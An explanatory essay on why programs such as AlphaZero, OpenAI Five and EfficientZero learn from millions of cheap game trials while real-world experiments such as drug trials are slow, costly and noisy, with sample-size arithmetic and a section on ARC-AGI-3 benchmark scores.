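# Unlimited cheap trials in games versus slow, costly experiments in the real world

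## What a trial costs and how many are needed

Learning by trial and error means acting, seeing what happens and acting differently next time. Computer programs have become very good at this in games, where an attempt costs almost nothing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played 44 million practice games of chess against itself in nine hours. Most questions outside games can't be tested so quickly and cheaply. To learn whether a new drug works, a company has to give it to patients and wait, often for years and after spending millions, and the answer may still be unclear. Testing a new material, a change of business strategy or a school reform involves much the same difficulties. How far each case differs from a game depends on a few quantities that apply to both chess games and drug trials.

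A trial is one attempt whose outcome a learner can observe. The learner may be a person, a company or a program, and what counts as one trial depends on who is learning. A statistician comparing two drugs counts each patient as a trial, while a company deciding which compounds to develop counts the entire clinical study as one trial and can afford only a few studies.

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that is higher for better outcomes) and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines it broadly, as learning to reach a goal by adapting to experience, whatever the mechanism. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, so it never runs out of games and always has an opponent of about its own strength. Few games are therefore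 wasted on hopeless or trivial positions.

Self-play needs a simulator, a program that computes the results of actions so that trials can run without acting in the real world. The rules of chess provide a perfect simulator, but a simulated robot arm only approximates the real one, so what a program learns in simulation may work less well on the real arm. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the mismatch between simulator and world the "reality gap". The resulting loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

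Some fields have no opponent but do have a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, provides one for mathematics, and a suite of tests does the same for software. Educating Silicon's blog post *Where is the world rich in feedback?* argues that a verifier gives a learner less information than a game does. A rejected proof comes with no hint of what would have made it acceptable, whereas any game that is not a draw shows which player is better.

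Learners also differ in how much they gain from each trial. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples a program needs to reach a given score on a given task. A program that needs 1,000 games to reach some score is therefore ten times as sample-efficient as one that needs 10,000, though the difference matters little when games are nearly free.

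### Five ways in which trials differ

Trials differ in price, delay, noise, repeatability and reversibility.

The most obvious difference between trials is their price. A cook can test whether soup needs salt on a single spoonful, but testing whether the kitchen belongs on the other side of the house means paying for a new kitchen. Simulated experience is among the cheapest kinds of trial. Dorner cites a 2019 system that generated a billion frames of play in a three-dimensional game world for about $25.

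Delay is the time between acting and learning the outcome. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists delay prominently among the obstacles that keep reinforcement learning out of factories, data centres and clinics. A single step on such a system can take from an hour to several months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward may come months after the action.

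Noise is anything that affects the outcome besides the action. A commuter who tries a new route and arrives five minutes early may have found a shortcut or just travelled on a quiet morning.

Repeatability is whether the learner can run the trial again under the same conditions. Parents who choose a school never find out how the same child would have done at another. Real machines have a milder form of this problem. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors point out that there is often only one machine, so the learner can't use the standard method of running thousands of copies in parallel. The machine also changes as its pumps and joints wear.

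Reversibility is whether a failure can be undone, the way a bad haircut grows out but a felled oak can't be restored. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, so a program that learns on one has to behave safely during training as well as afterwards. At the extreme, a failure prevents any further attempts, so ordinary trial and error stops working.

A trial can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The apple tree is cheap but slow, a car crash test is quick but expensive, and an online advertisement is cheap and quick but very noisy. Educating Silicon sorts fields by only two of the five properties, the price and speed of feedback. It places games at one end, clicks and purchases near them, and the physical world at the other end. This is a reasonable first classification, but it groups cheap, fast trials that might destroy the equipment with those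 that can't.

### Two budgets

The money a learner spends is roughly the number of trials multiplied by the price of each. The time it spends is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the delay per round. A round is a batch of trials run in parallel, whose results are used to choose the next batch.

A gardener who plants a hundred varieties of bean at once will learn far more than a neighbour who plants one, but both must wait until the harvest. Running trials side by side adds information to each round but does not shorten it. If a round takes a year, ten rounds take ten years, however many trials each one contains.

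To some extent a learner can buy its way out of rounds by paying for more trials. Suppose an unknown quantity lies in one of a million equal intervals, and each trial shows, without any noise, whether it lies above or below a chosen point. A learner that runs one trial at a time can halve the range each time and finish after 20. A learner in a hurry tests many points at once:

| Rounds | Trials per round | Trials in all | Time, if the delay is one year |
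|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 years |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 6 years |
| 3 | 99 | 297 | 3 years |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 | 2 years |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 1 year |

Cutting the time to an answer from twenty years to three takes 277 extra trials, which is a bargain if trials are cheap. Cutting it from two years to one takes almost a million extra trials, and no amount of money can cut it to six months.

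Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, study a learner that has to find the best of several options from noisy results. They distinguish the number of trials (sample complexity) from the number of rounds in which those trials are run (batch complexity). They note that an advertiser can adapt after nearly every click, but a doctor who waits months for each outcome cannot. They prove that a learner who wants to stay close to the smallest possible number of trials needs a minimum number of rounds, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty. The learner doesn't know beforehand how close the best option and the runner-up are, so the first round may have too few trials to tell them apart or more than it needs. If the learner knows the difficulty in advance, the paper's method never needs more than five rounds.

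Medicine often has to make do with fewer. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives three as a realistic number of rounds for clinical trials, far below the number of patients. In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) calculated how much harm such a limit does when doctors choose between two treatments for T patients. They measured regret, the total benefit that patients lose because some of them receive the worse treatment. If doctors could adapt after every patient, the worst-case regret would grow as the square root of T. With two rounds it grows as T to the power 2/3, with three as T to the power 4/7, and with four as T to the power 8/15. For 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives 464 for two rounds, 193 for three and 136 for four, compared with 100 for adapting after every patient,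 so four well-sized rounds do nearly as well as full adaptation.

Both results are encouraging, but they assume a fixed list of options. A chemist who uses this year's failures to invent next year's compounds has no such list, so neither theorem guarantees that three or four rounds will be enough.

### How many trials one comparison takes

Noise decides how many trials have to go into a round. The commuter can drive each route on many mornings and compare the averages, and the statistics of drug testing supply a rule for how many. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered it to statisticians who need a rough answer in a meeting with no computer at hand:

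n = 16 × s² / d²

Here n is the number of trials in each of the two groups, d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect, and s² is the variance, which measures how widely individual outcomes scatter. Its square root, s, is the standard deviation. The rule assumes the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. A 5% significance level means that if the treatments are equally good, researchers will wrongly find a difference in one study out of twenty. With 80% power, they will detect a difference of size d, if it exists, in four studies out of five.

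Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a short derivation. The standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is its typical chance error, is √(2s²/n). To hold false alarms to 5%, researchers accept a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold four times out of five, the true difference, d, must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2s²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 × s²/d², with the 15.7 usually rounded to 16.

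Because d enters as a square, small effects are very expensive:

| Difference, in standard deviations | Trials per group | Trials in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

If a toxin lowers IQ by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is half a standard deviation, and detecting it takes 64 people per group. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,600 per group, and halving the effect quadruples the number needed. The same calculation works for successes and failures. If a drug helps 45% of patients and a placebo helps 35%, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and each group needs 384 people. Many studies cannot recruit nearly enough people. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on statistical power, describes even 1,000 participants as often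 too expensive outside medicine.

Lehr stressed that the rule is crude. Stricter standards raise the 16 to 21 for 90% power, or to 23.5 for 1% significance. The larger uncertainty is usually in the inputs, since researchers have to guess d and s before they have any data. In a Columbia University simulation of the IQ example, with both guesses uncertain by about a point, the number needed per group ranged from about 30 to 160. A different rule applies to failures so rare that none may occur during testing. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

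Detecting a small difference takes many trials in chess too. In February 2026 a developer of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, simplified one formula in its code. To check that the change had not weakened the program, the project ran 51,936 fast games and then 233,772 slower ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260213-0615* (2026). In the slower games the new version won 59,502, lost 59,499 and drew the rest. Chess developers can run that many trials, but a drug company would need patients on the same scale to rule out so slight a difference between two pills.

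Noise mostly adds to a trial's cost in money rather than time. If each patient costs $10,000, an illustrative figure, a study that can detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation costs $32 million, and one that can detect an effect half that size costs $128 million. The larger study need not take longer, provided enough patients exist and the company can enrol them all at once. Measuring more precisely, when possible, is cheaper than enrolling more patients. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, as doubling the effect would.

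### Three questions

What the gap between games and the real world means for AI depends on three questions. One is sample efficiency, or how few trials a learner needs. A program that starts with no knowledge needs the full number of trials in the table above for every noisy comparison. A program that brings knowledge from elsewhere might skip most of those comparisons, but it is unclear how far that can go.

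Another question is how much of science machines can automate while experiments stay slow. The answer may differ by stage. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates the small early studies of a drug, which researchers can finish fairly quickly and learn from, from the large ones that validate it. It predicts that the cost of the large studies will still matter even if AI designs much better drugs.

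Opinions differ most on how fast AI's capability in the real world can grow. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experience takes may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a more optimistic camp, which expects an AI that has automated its own research to learn new fields mostly from data it generates itself, with a little real-world testing to confirm that the method works. By contrast, Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that some of the data cancer research needs does not exist yet and will accumulate only as fast as people age.

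## AlphaZero: 44 million games in nine hours

AlphaZero started out knowing only the rules of chess, and after four hours of practice it was stronger than Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how it learned. With almost no changes, AlphaZero was also trained on Go and on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

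### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a board position, it assigns each possible move a probability, as a first guess at what to play. It also predicts the result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The parameters start out random, so both guesses are useless at first.

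The search improves on these guesses by looking ahead. Before every move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position to a new one, where the network predicts the result. The simulations favour moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good predictions or that the search has rarely tried. The share of the 800 simulations that began with each move gives a second, better-informed set of probabilities. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these probabilities, then does the same for the other side. Only the finished game counts as a trial, because the simulations are part of how the program chooses each move.

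The program records the game's result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It then pairs each position from the game with two targets, the search's shares and the final result. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's guesses come closer to both. In the next games, the search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network again learns to match.

The adjustments reduce a quantity that engineers call the loss, which has nothing to do with losing a game:

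l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result and v is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares πₐ, the share of simulations the search gave to move a, with pₐ, the network's probability for that move, and adds up over all moves. If the search split its simulations 70/30 between two moves to which the network had given 20% and 80%, the term is 1.19. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also gives 70% and 30%. The last term, in which θ stands for the parameters and c is a constant, penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

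AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a new version of its network for practice games only if that version won 55% of its test games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero skips this test and always plays with the latest parameters.

### Three training runs

Silver and his co-authors trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. They measured the chess copy against Stockfish, the shogi copy against the 2017 computer champion Elmo, and the Go copy against AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

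| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games per second | 1,360 | 560 | 170 |
| Thinking time per move | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Passed its benchmark opponent after | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Games played by then (estimate) | 19 million | 4 million | 5 million |

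Games per second is the number of games divided by the training time. The last row assumes that AlphaZero played at a steady rate throughout training.

The team published a fuller account a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). It gives the same times for chess but much longer ones for Go, where AlphaZero trained for 13 days and took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee. It also reports a longer match against Stockfish under tournament conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

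AlphaZero trained quickly because it used many machines and because each game was short. It played its practice games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. That works out to about 8,800 chess games per chip, or one every 3.7 seconds.

At one trial a day, a learner would need about 120,000 years to complete 44 million trials. Even 5,000 laboratories, each completing one trial a day, would need 24 years.

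The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* put the cost of repeating that program's three-day run at about $3 million, based on a rental price of $6.50 per chip per hour in March 2018. At the same rate, AlphaZero's chess training would have cost just under $300,000, or about two-thirds of a cent per game. Google makes the chips and has the same parent company as DeepMind, so the real cost was presumably lower. At $10,000 per trial, the cost per patient in the earlier example, 44 million trials would cost $440 billion.

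### Why it took so many games

The network learns very little from early games. When both sides move at random, each makes dozens of blunders, and the winner is whichever side blunders less at the end. The network has to find faint patterns in these games, such as the advantage of an extra queen, before it can learn anything subtler.

Even between good players, a game of chess yields only one result: a win, a draw or a loss. That is at most 1.6 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) for some 80 moves. The result also doesn't show which moves led to it. If White wins, training labels every position White faced as winning, including the one just after a terrible move that Black failed to punish. Only an average over many games can separate the good moves from the bad ones that happened to occur in wins.

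Lehr's rule gives an idea of how many. Suppose two players are evenly matched, draws are rare, and a better move in some position raises White's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the results have a standard deviation of about 1, and the average result differs by 0.02. A learner that looked only at results would need 16 × 1² / 0.02² = 40,000 games with each move to detect the difference, and chess has a vast number of positions. AlphaZero needs far fewer because its network applies what it learns in one position to similar ones, and because its search supplies a target for every move instead of one for the whole game.

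The network's knowledge also goes out of date. An attack that beats the program early in training may fail a few hours later, when the program defends better. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Ilya Sutskever, then research director of the AI company OpenAI, describes this as the strength of self-play, because the opponent immediately exploits every small discovery. Because the opponent keeps changing, the program also has to keep producing new games.

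AlphaZero probably used many more games than it had to, because its designers had little reason to limit them. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions in all. At 80 moves a game, the practice games contained about 3.5 billion, so the network trained on the average position less than once. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, a program that also starts from random play. It overtook ELF OpenGo, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, after 19 days on about 27 graphics chips, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation. One of its improvements was to train the network to predict later moves as well, which extracts more information from each game. KataGo saved computation and not necessarily games, but its results suggest that AlphaZero didn't need all 44 million.

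Losing a game did AlphaZero no harm. A lost game uses the same electricity as a won one, and the next game starts afresh. In self-play, the network also learns from both the winning and losing sides. AlphaZero was even designed to take risks that would be unacceptable in surgery or aviation. During training, it added random noise to the network's move probabilities so that it would sometimes try moves the network rated poorly and test whether those ratings were wrong.

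### Longer games: Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game through self-play and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. They played a slightly reduced version, with 17 of the 117 playable characters. A single game takes about 20,000 decisions.

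OpenAI (2019) put the program's practice at 45,000 years of play, or about 250 years for each day of training. At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly half a billion games. The games ran at about half the normal speed because this let the machines run slightly more than twice as many at once. Each game therefore took about 90 minutes, and reaching 250 years a day required roughly 180,000 games running at the same time.

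A win or a loss comes after 20,000 decisions, so it gives very little information about any one of them. The designers therefore added smaller rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources, and found them important for successful training. Such rewards are surrogate outcomes, quick measurements used in place of the slow outcome that matters. The system also sent off data for training about once a minute while games were still being played.

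The people who built OpenAI Five had far fewer trials than the program did. Each of their trials was an entire training run, which took 180 days spread over ten months. Berner and his co-authors write that experiments of this size were too expensive to investigate every detail of the design. It was also impractical to start again whenever they changed the program or the game's publisher changed the rules. They found ways to carry the trained network over to the new version, which they did more than twenty times.

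StarCraft II, in which players build armies on a partly hidden map, showed that even millions of simulated games may not be enough for a program to discover good strategies by itself. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each version of its StarCraft program practised for up to 200 years of playing time within 14 days. At ten minutes a game, that is about 10 million games. Yet *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes discovering new strategies through simple self-play as intractable. A program that plays at random will hardly ever complete a sensible plan that takes thousands of steps, so there is little good play to reward.

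DeepMind got around this by training AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games first. Imitation alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. AlphaStar then practised in a league of current and past versions of itself, which kept it from forgetting how to beat older strategies. It won 5–0 against each of two professionals in December 2018, and a later version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

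All these programs practised far more than any human could:

- *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games of Go in his life. AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more by the time the two met, at least 2,000 times as many.
- For chess, Decision Science News deliberately overestimated the experience of a young grandmaster at 100 games a day for ten years, or 365,000 games. AlphaZero had played more than 50 times as many when it passed Stockfish.
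- Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told PCGamesInsider.biz that a human needs up to 20,000 hours to reach a professional standard at Dota 2. That is 2.3 years of play without sleep, and OpenAI Five had about 20,000 times as much.

People start with a lifetime of knowledge from outside the game, and other programs have learned games from much less play. The ratios therefore measure how much practice these methods used, and a better learner might need only a small fraction of it.

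### How self-play scores on the five properties

Self-play is very cheap, at under a cent for a game of chess. The wait for a result varies more: AlphaZero got one every few seconds on each chip, while OpenAI Five needed an hour and a half to complete a game and relied on partial rewards in the meantime.

Games are almost perfectly repeatable. A program can return to any position any number of times, and nothing wears out. AlphaZero's designers also repeated whole training runs and found similar performance each time. Games are also completely reversible, since no defeat carries over into the next game.

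Noise is the one property on which self-play does badly. When players are evenly matched, the result is close to a coin toss, so a single game gives almost no evidence of whether a change was an improvement. But AlphaZero's chips played 1,360 games a second, so they could play the 80,000 games needed to compare those two moves in about a minute.

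## Learning a new game from few attempts

AlphaZero's designers had little reason to limit how many games it played, but other researchers have tried to find out how little practice a program can learn from. Their usual test is Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes this as roughly the time a person needs to become reasonably good.

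Earlier programs played for far longer. DQN, which DeepMind trained on dozens of Atari games in 2015, used 200 million frames per game, or nearly 39 days of play. Dorner found that within five years the most ambitious projects were using 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play. About half of the improvement in scores over that period came from the extra play.

### Practising in a learned model

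EfficientZero, one of the most successful programs on this test, needs fewer trials because it learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. AlphaZero also looked ahead, but its designers gave it the rules of chess, while EfficientZero has to work out the rules of each Atari game from the screen.

The program uses three connected networks. The first compresses the screen into a list of numbers that describes the situation. The second takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the next description and any points scored. The third rates the available actions and predicts the future score. By chaining these predictions, the program can follow many lines of play several steps ahead before it acts in the real game.

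Most frames bring no points, so a program that learned only from points would learn very slowly. EfficientZero also compares each predicted description with the one it computes from the next real screen, so almost every action helps correct the model, whereas a whole game of chess yields a single result. It also returns to old screens, searches again with its improved model and trains on the better choices it finds. This lets it learn from the same few seconds of play many times.

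DreamerV3 also learns a model, but uses it to generate many short stretches of imaginary play, about 15 steps each. It trains its strategy on them, much as AlphaZero trained on games against itself. The imaginary play requires only computation, but it is no more accurate than the model, so if the program has never reached the second level of a game, it can't practise that level.

Researchers report results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human reference player scores 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes the reference scores to professional players, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they practiced for two hours. The human and the program have therefore spent about the same time on the game.

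EfficientZero's designers reported in 2021 that its average score was nearly twice the human score and its median was slightly above it. That was close to DQN's performance, with 1/500 of the play. A 500-fold reduction in under seven years means sample efficiency doubled about every nine months, slightly faster than the 10 to 18 months Dorner had estimated from results up to 2020. EfficientZero V2, released in 2024, raised the average to about 2.4 times the human score and the median to about 1.3 times. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still ranked V2 first in July 2025.

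Average scores hide large differences between games. The table gives the best score among the five programs that *NASDAQ* (2026) compares, for each of the first nine games in alphabetical order. Some strong programs outside the five, including EfficientZero V2, do much better on some of these games. The difference is small on Alien and Amidar, where a program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 1,205 and 292.

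| Game | Random play | Human | Best of the five programs | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,183 | 14% |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 223 | 13% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 695 | 91% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 1,320 | 13% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 398 | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 18 | 57% |
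| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 2,222 | 21% |

The scores in the table average 111% of the human level, but only the Boxing score is above that level. The median, 52%, better represents these five programs. Two hours of practice is also a low standard for a person. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* mentions programs that average more than 100 times the reference score and still fall far short of human world records.

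### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Each Atari program starts with no knowledge and learns one game. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system that already knows a great deal can work out an unfamiliar game within a few hundred actions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who got through a level by luck soon gets stuck.

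According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass the levels after the introductory one by chance.

Each action is a trial, because the player sees its effect at once, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. For each level,

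score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. A system can earn slightly more than full credit on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a system that has used five times as many actions as the human. Thinking doesn't lower the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing credit.

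The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it is harder to match than the average test-centre visitor's performance.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, but scores then rose quickly. All scores in the table are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test companies' models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
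|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long histories to fit the model's context window, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-setup scores for November come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who gives GPT-6.2's in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but it must be the adapted one if Fable scored 79% on the standard one.

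OpenAI had argued for the change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level under the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, but the adapted setup is more informative about how many trials a learner needs, because no human player has to forget their reasoning after every move. Memory makes a large difference. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one.

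In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Brute-force search programs still do, but leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have inferred a game's rules.

The model needs a lot of computation to do this. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human players cost $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Spending that much to save key presses makes little sense in a game, where they are free, but it would be well worth it in a study that costs $10,000 per patient if the same reasoning could replace even one patient.

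Skill at learning ARC-AGI-3 games from few attempts may not carry over far to real-world experiments, because the games have no noise. A key does the same thing every time in the same situation, so one press can settle a question about the rules. A player can also undo a move or restart the level. If a key worked only slightly more often than chance, Lehr's rule for estimating sample sizes implies that even the cleverest player would need hundreds of presses to notice.

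### Three ways to need fewer trials

EfficientZero and GPT-6 Astra both learn from little play, but in different ways. EfficientZero starts with random parameters and gets more out of each trial by practising in a learned model of the game. GPT-6 Astra relies on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. It has already learned about mazes, keys, enemies and gravity before it plays a new game, so it only has to find out which of these the game contains.

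A language model can also learn during the game, without any change to its network, because it can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. If the window shows that each of the last three clicks on a green block removed that block, the model can use this to plan its next move. AlphaZero could learn only by adjusting its parameters over many games. Learning in the context window is much faster, but what the model learns is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves a record of it. The window is also limited, and a few hundred ARC-AGI-3 screens, at 4,096 cells each, can fill it.

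The older approach did poorly on ARC-AGI-3. StochasticGoose, the Tufa Labs entry that won a preview competition in 2025, used reinforcement learning to train a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. A year later, Tufa Labs was leading the main competition with a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs (ARC Prize, 2026). The company won in December with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That score is well below those of the best commercial models, but the winning system is open source and runs offline.

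*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Schema, a system that combines all three ways. Schema is a harness, which is software that passes observations to a language model and carries out the model's actions. The language model writes the game's rules as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything that has happened so far, and corrects any mismatch. It then uses the program to look for a winning plan and tries the plan in the real game. This is practice in a learned model, as in EfficientZero, except that the learned model is readable code that a language model can write after a few observations.

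On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema, with the same parameters in both cases. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's benefit. The system replayed any game on which it had scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and harness designers can study them in advance.

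Researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but left it at 0% on another game. Some of what looks like fast learning by the model may therefore be knowledge that people put into the harness.

### Do humans learn from far less?

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five needed far more experience than humans, practising for many human lifetimes. Newer systems do not always need more, counting only experience with the game itself. EfficientZero V2 does better than a person on the median Atari game after the same two hours of play, and GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than the median person in ARC-AGI-3.

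But neither people nor language models come to a new game without experience. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared their playthroughs with published records of AI systems playing the same games. The successful human playthroughs averaged about 950 actions, roughly a hundredth of the Atari allowance.

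People worked out 4.0% of the rules they recognised before seeing them operate, and language models in specially built harnesses worked out 7% to 11% of theirs. In about a quarter of the human playthroughs, the player compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One thought an object might be a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games. The models made such comparisons in 21.8% of their successful runs, for example by relating one game to peg solitaire. The human figures are probably too low, since people don't voice every thought.

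The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to exclude this kind of help by barring letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and by avoiding resemblances to existing games. They deliberately let the games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall, that some shapes lie inside others and that some objects pursue goals. People have this knowledge long before they play, whether they were born with it or learned it as babies.

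A fair comparison has to count the experience that both the human and the program had before starting the game. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or 63,000 times the play time EfficientZero is allowed on each Atari game. EfficientZero has no such earlier experience, which makes its scores more impressive than they look.

A language model, by contrast, has taken in far more words than a person. If it trains on ten trillion words, an illustrative figure of about the right size for a large model, and the 20-year-old has heard or read 20,000 words a day, the model has taken in almost 70,000 times as many. But it has had none of the person's experience of moving about and handling things, so no single ratio can show which of them has learned from less.

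Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to count. If every ancestor's life was a trial, humans have had the longest training run of all. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so very little of that experience can have reached the individual as detailed knowledge. Evolution may instead have supplied a good way of learning and a readiness to notice objects and other minds. A comparison that counts evolution should also count the thousands of failed experiments that led engineers to today's networks and training methods.

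Pretraining may include practice on the test. While solving an earlier ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual numbering of colours without being told it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. A company can also have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, and repeat this millions of times. If companies did this with games like those in ARC-AGI-3, it would explain part of the rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. The foundation guards against this by making the hidden games different from the public ones, but the two sets still share a format and basic ideas.

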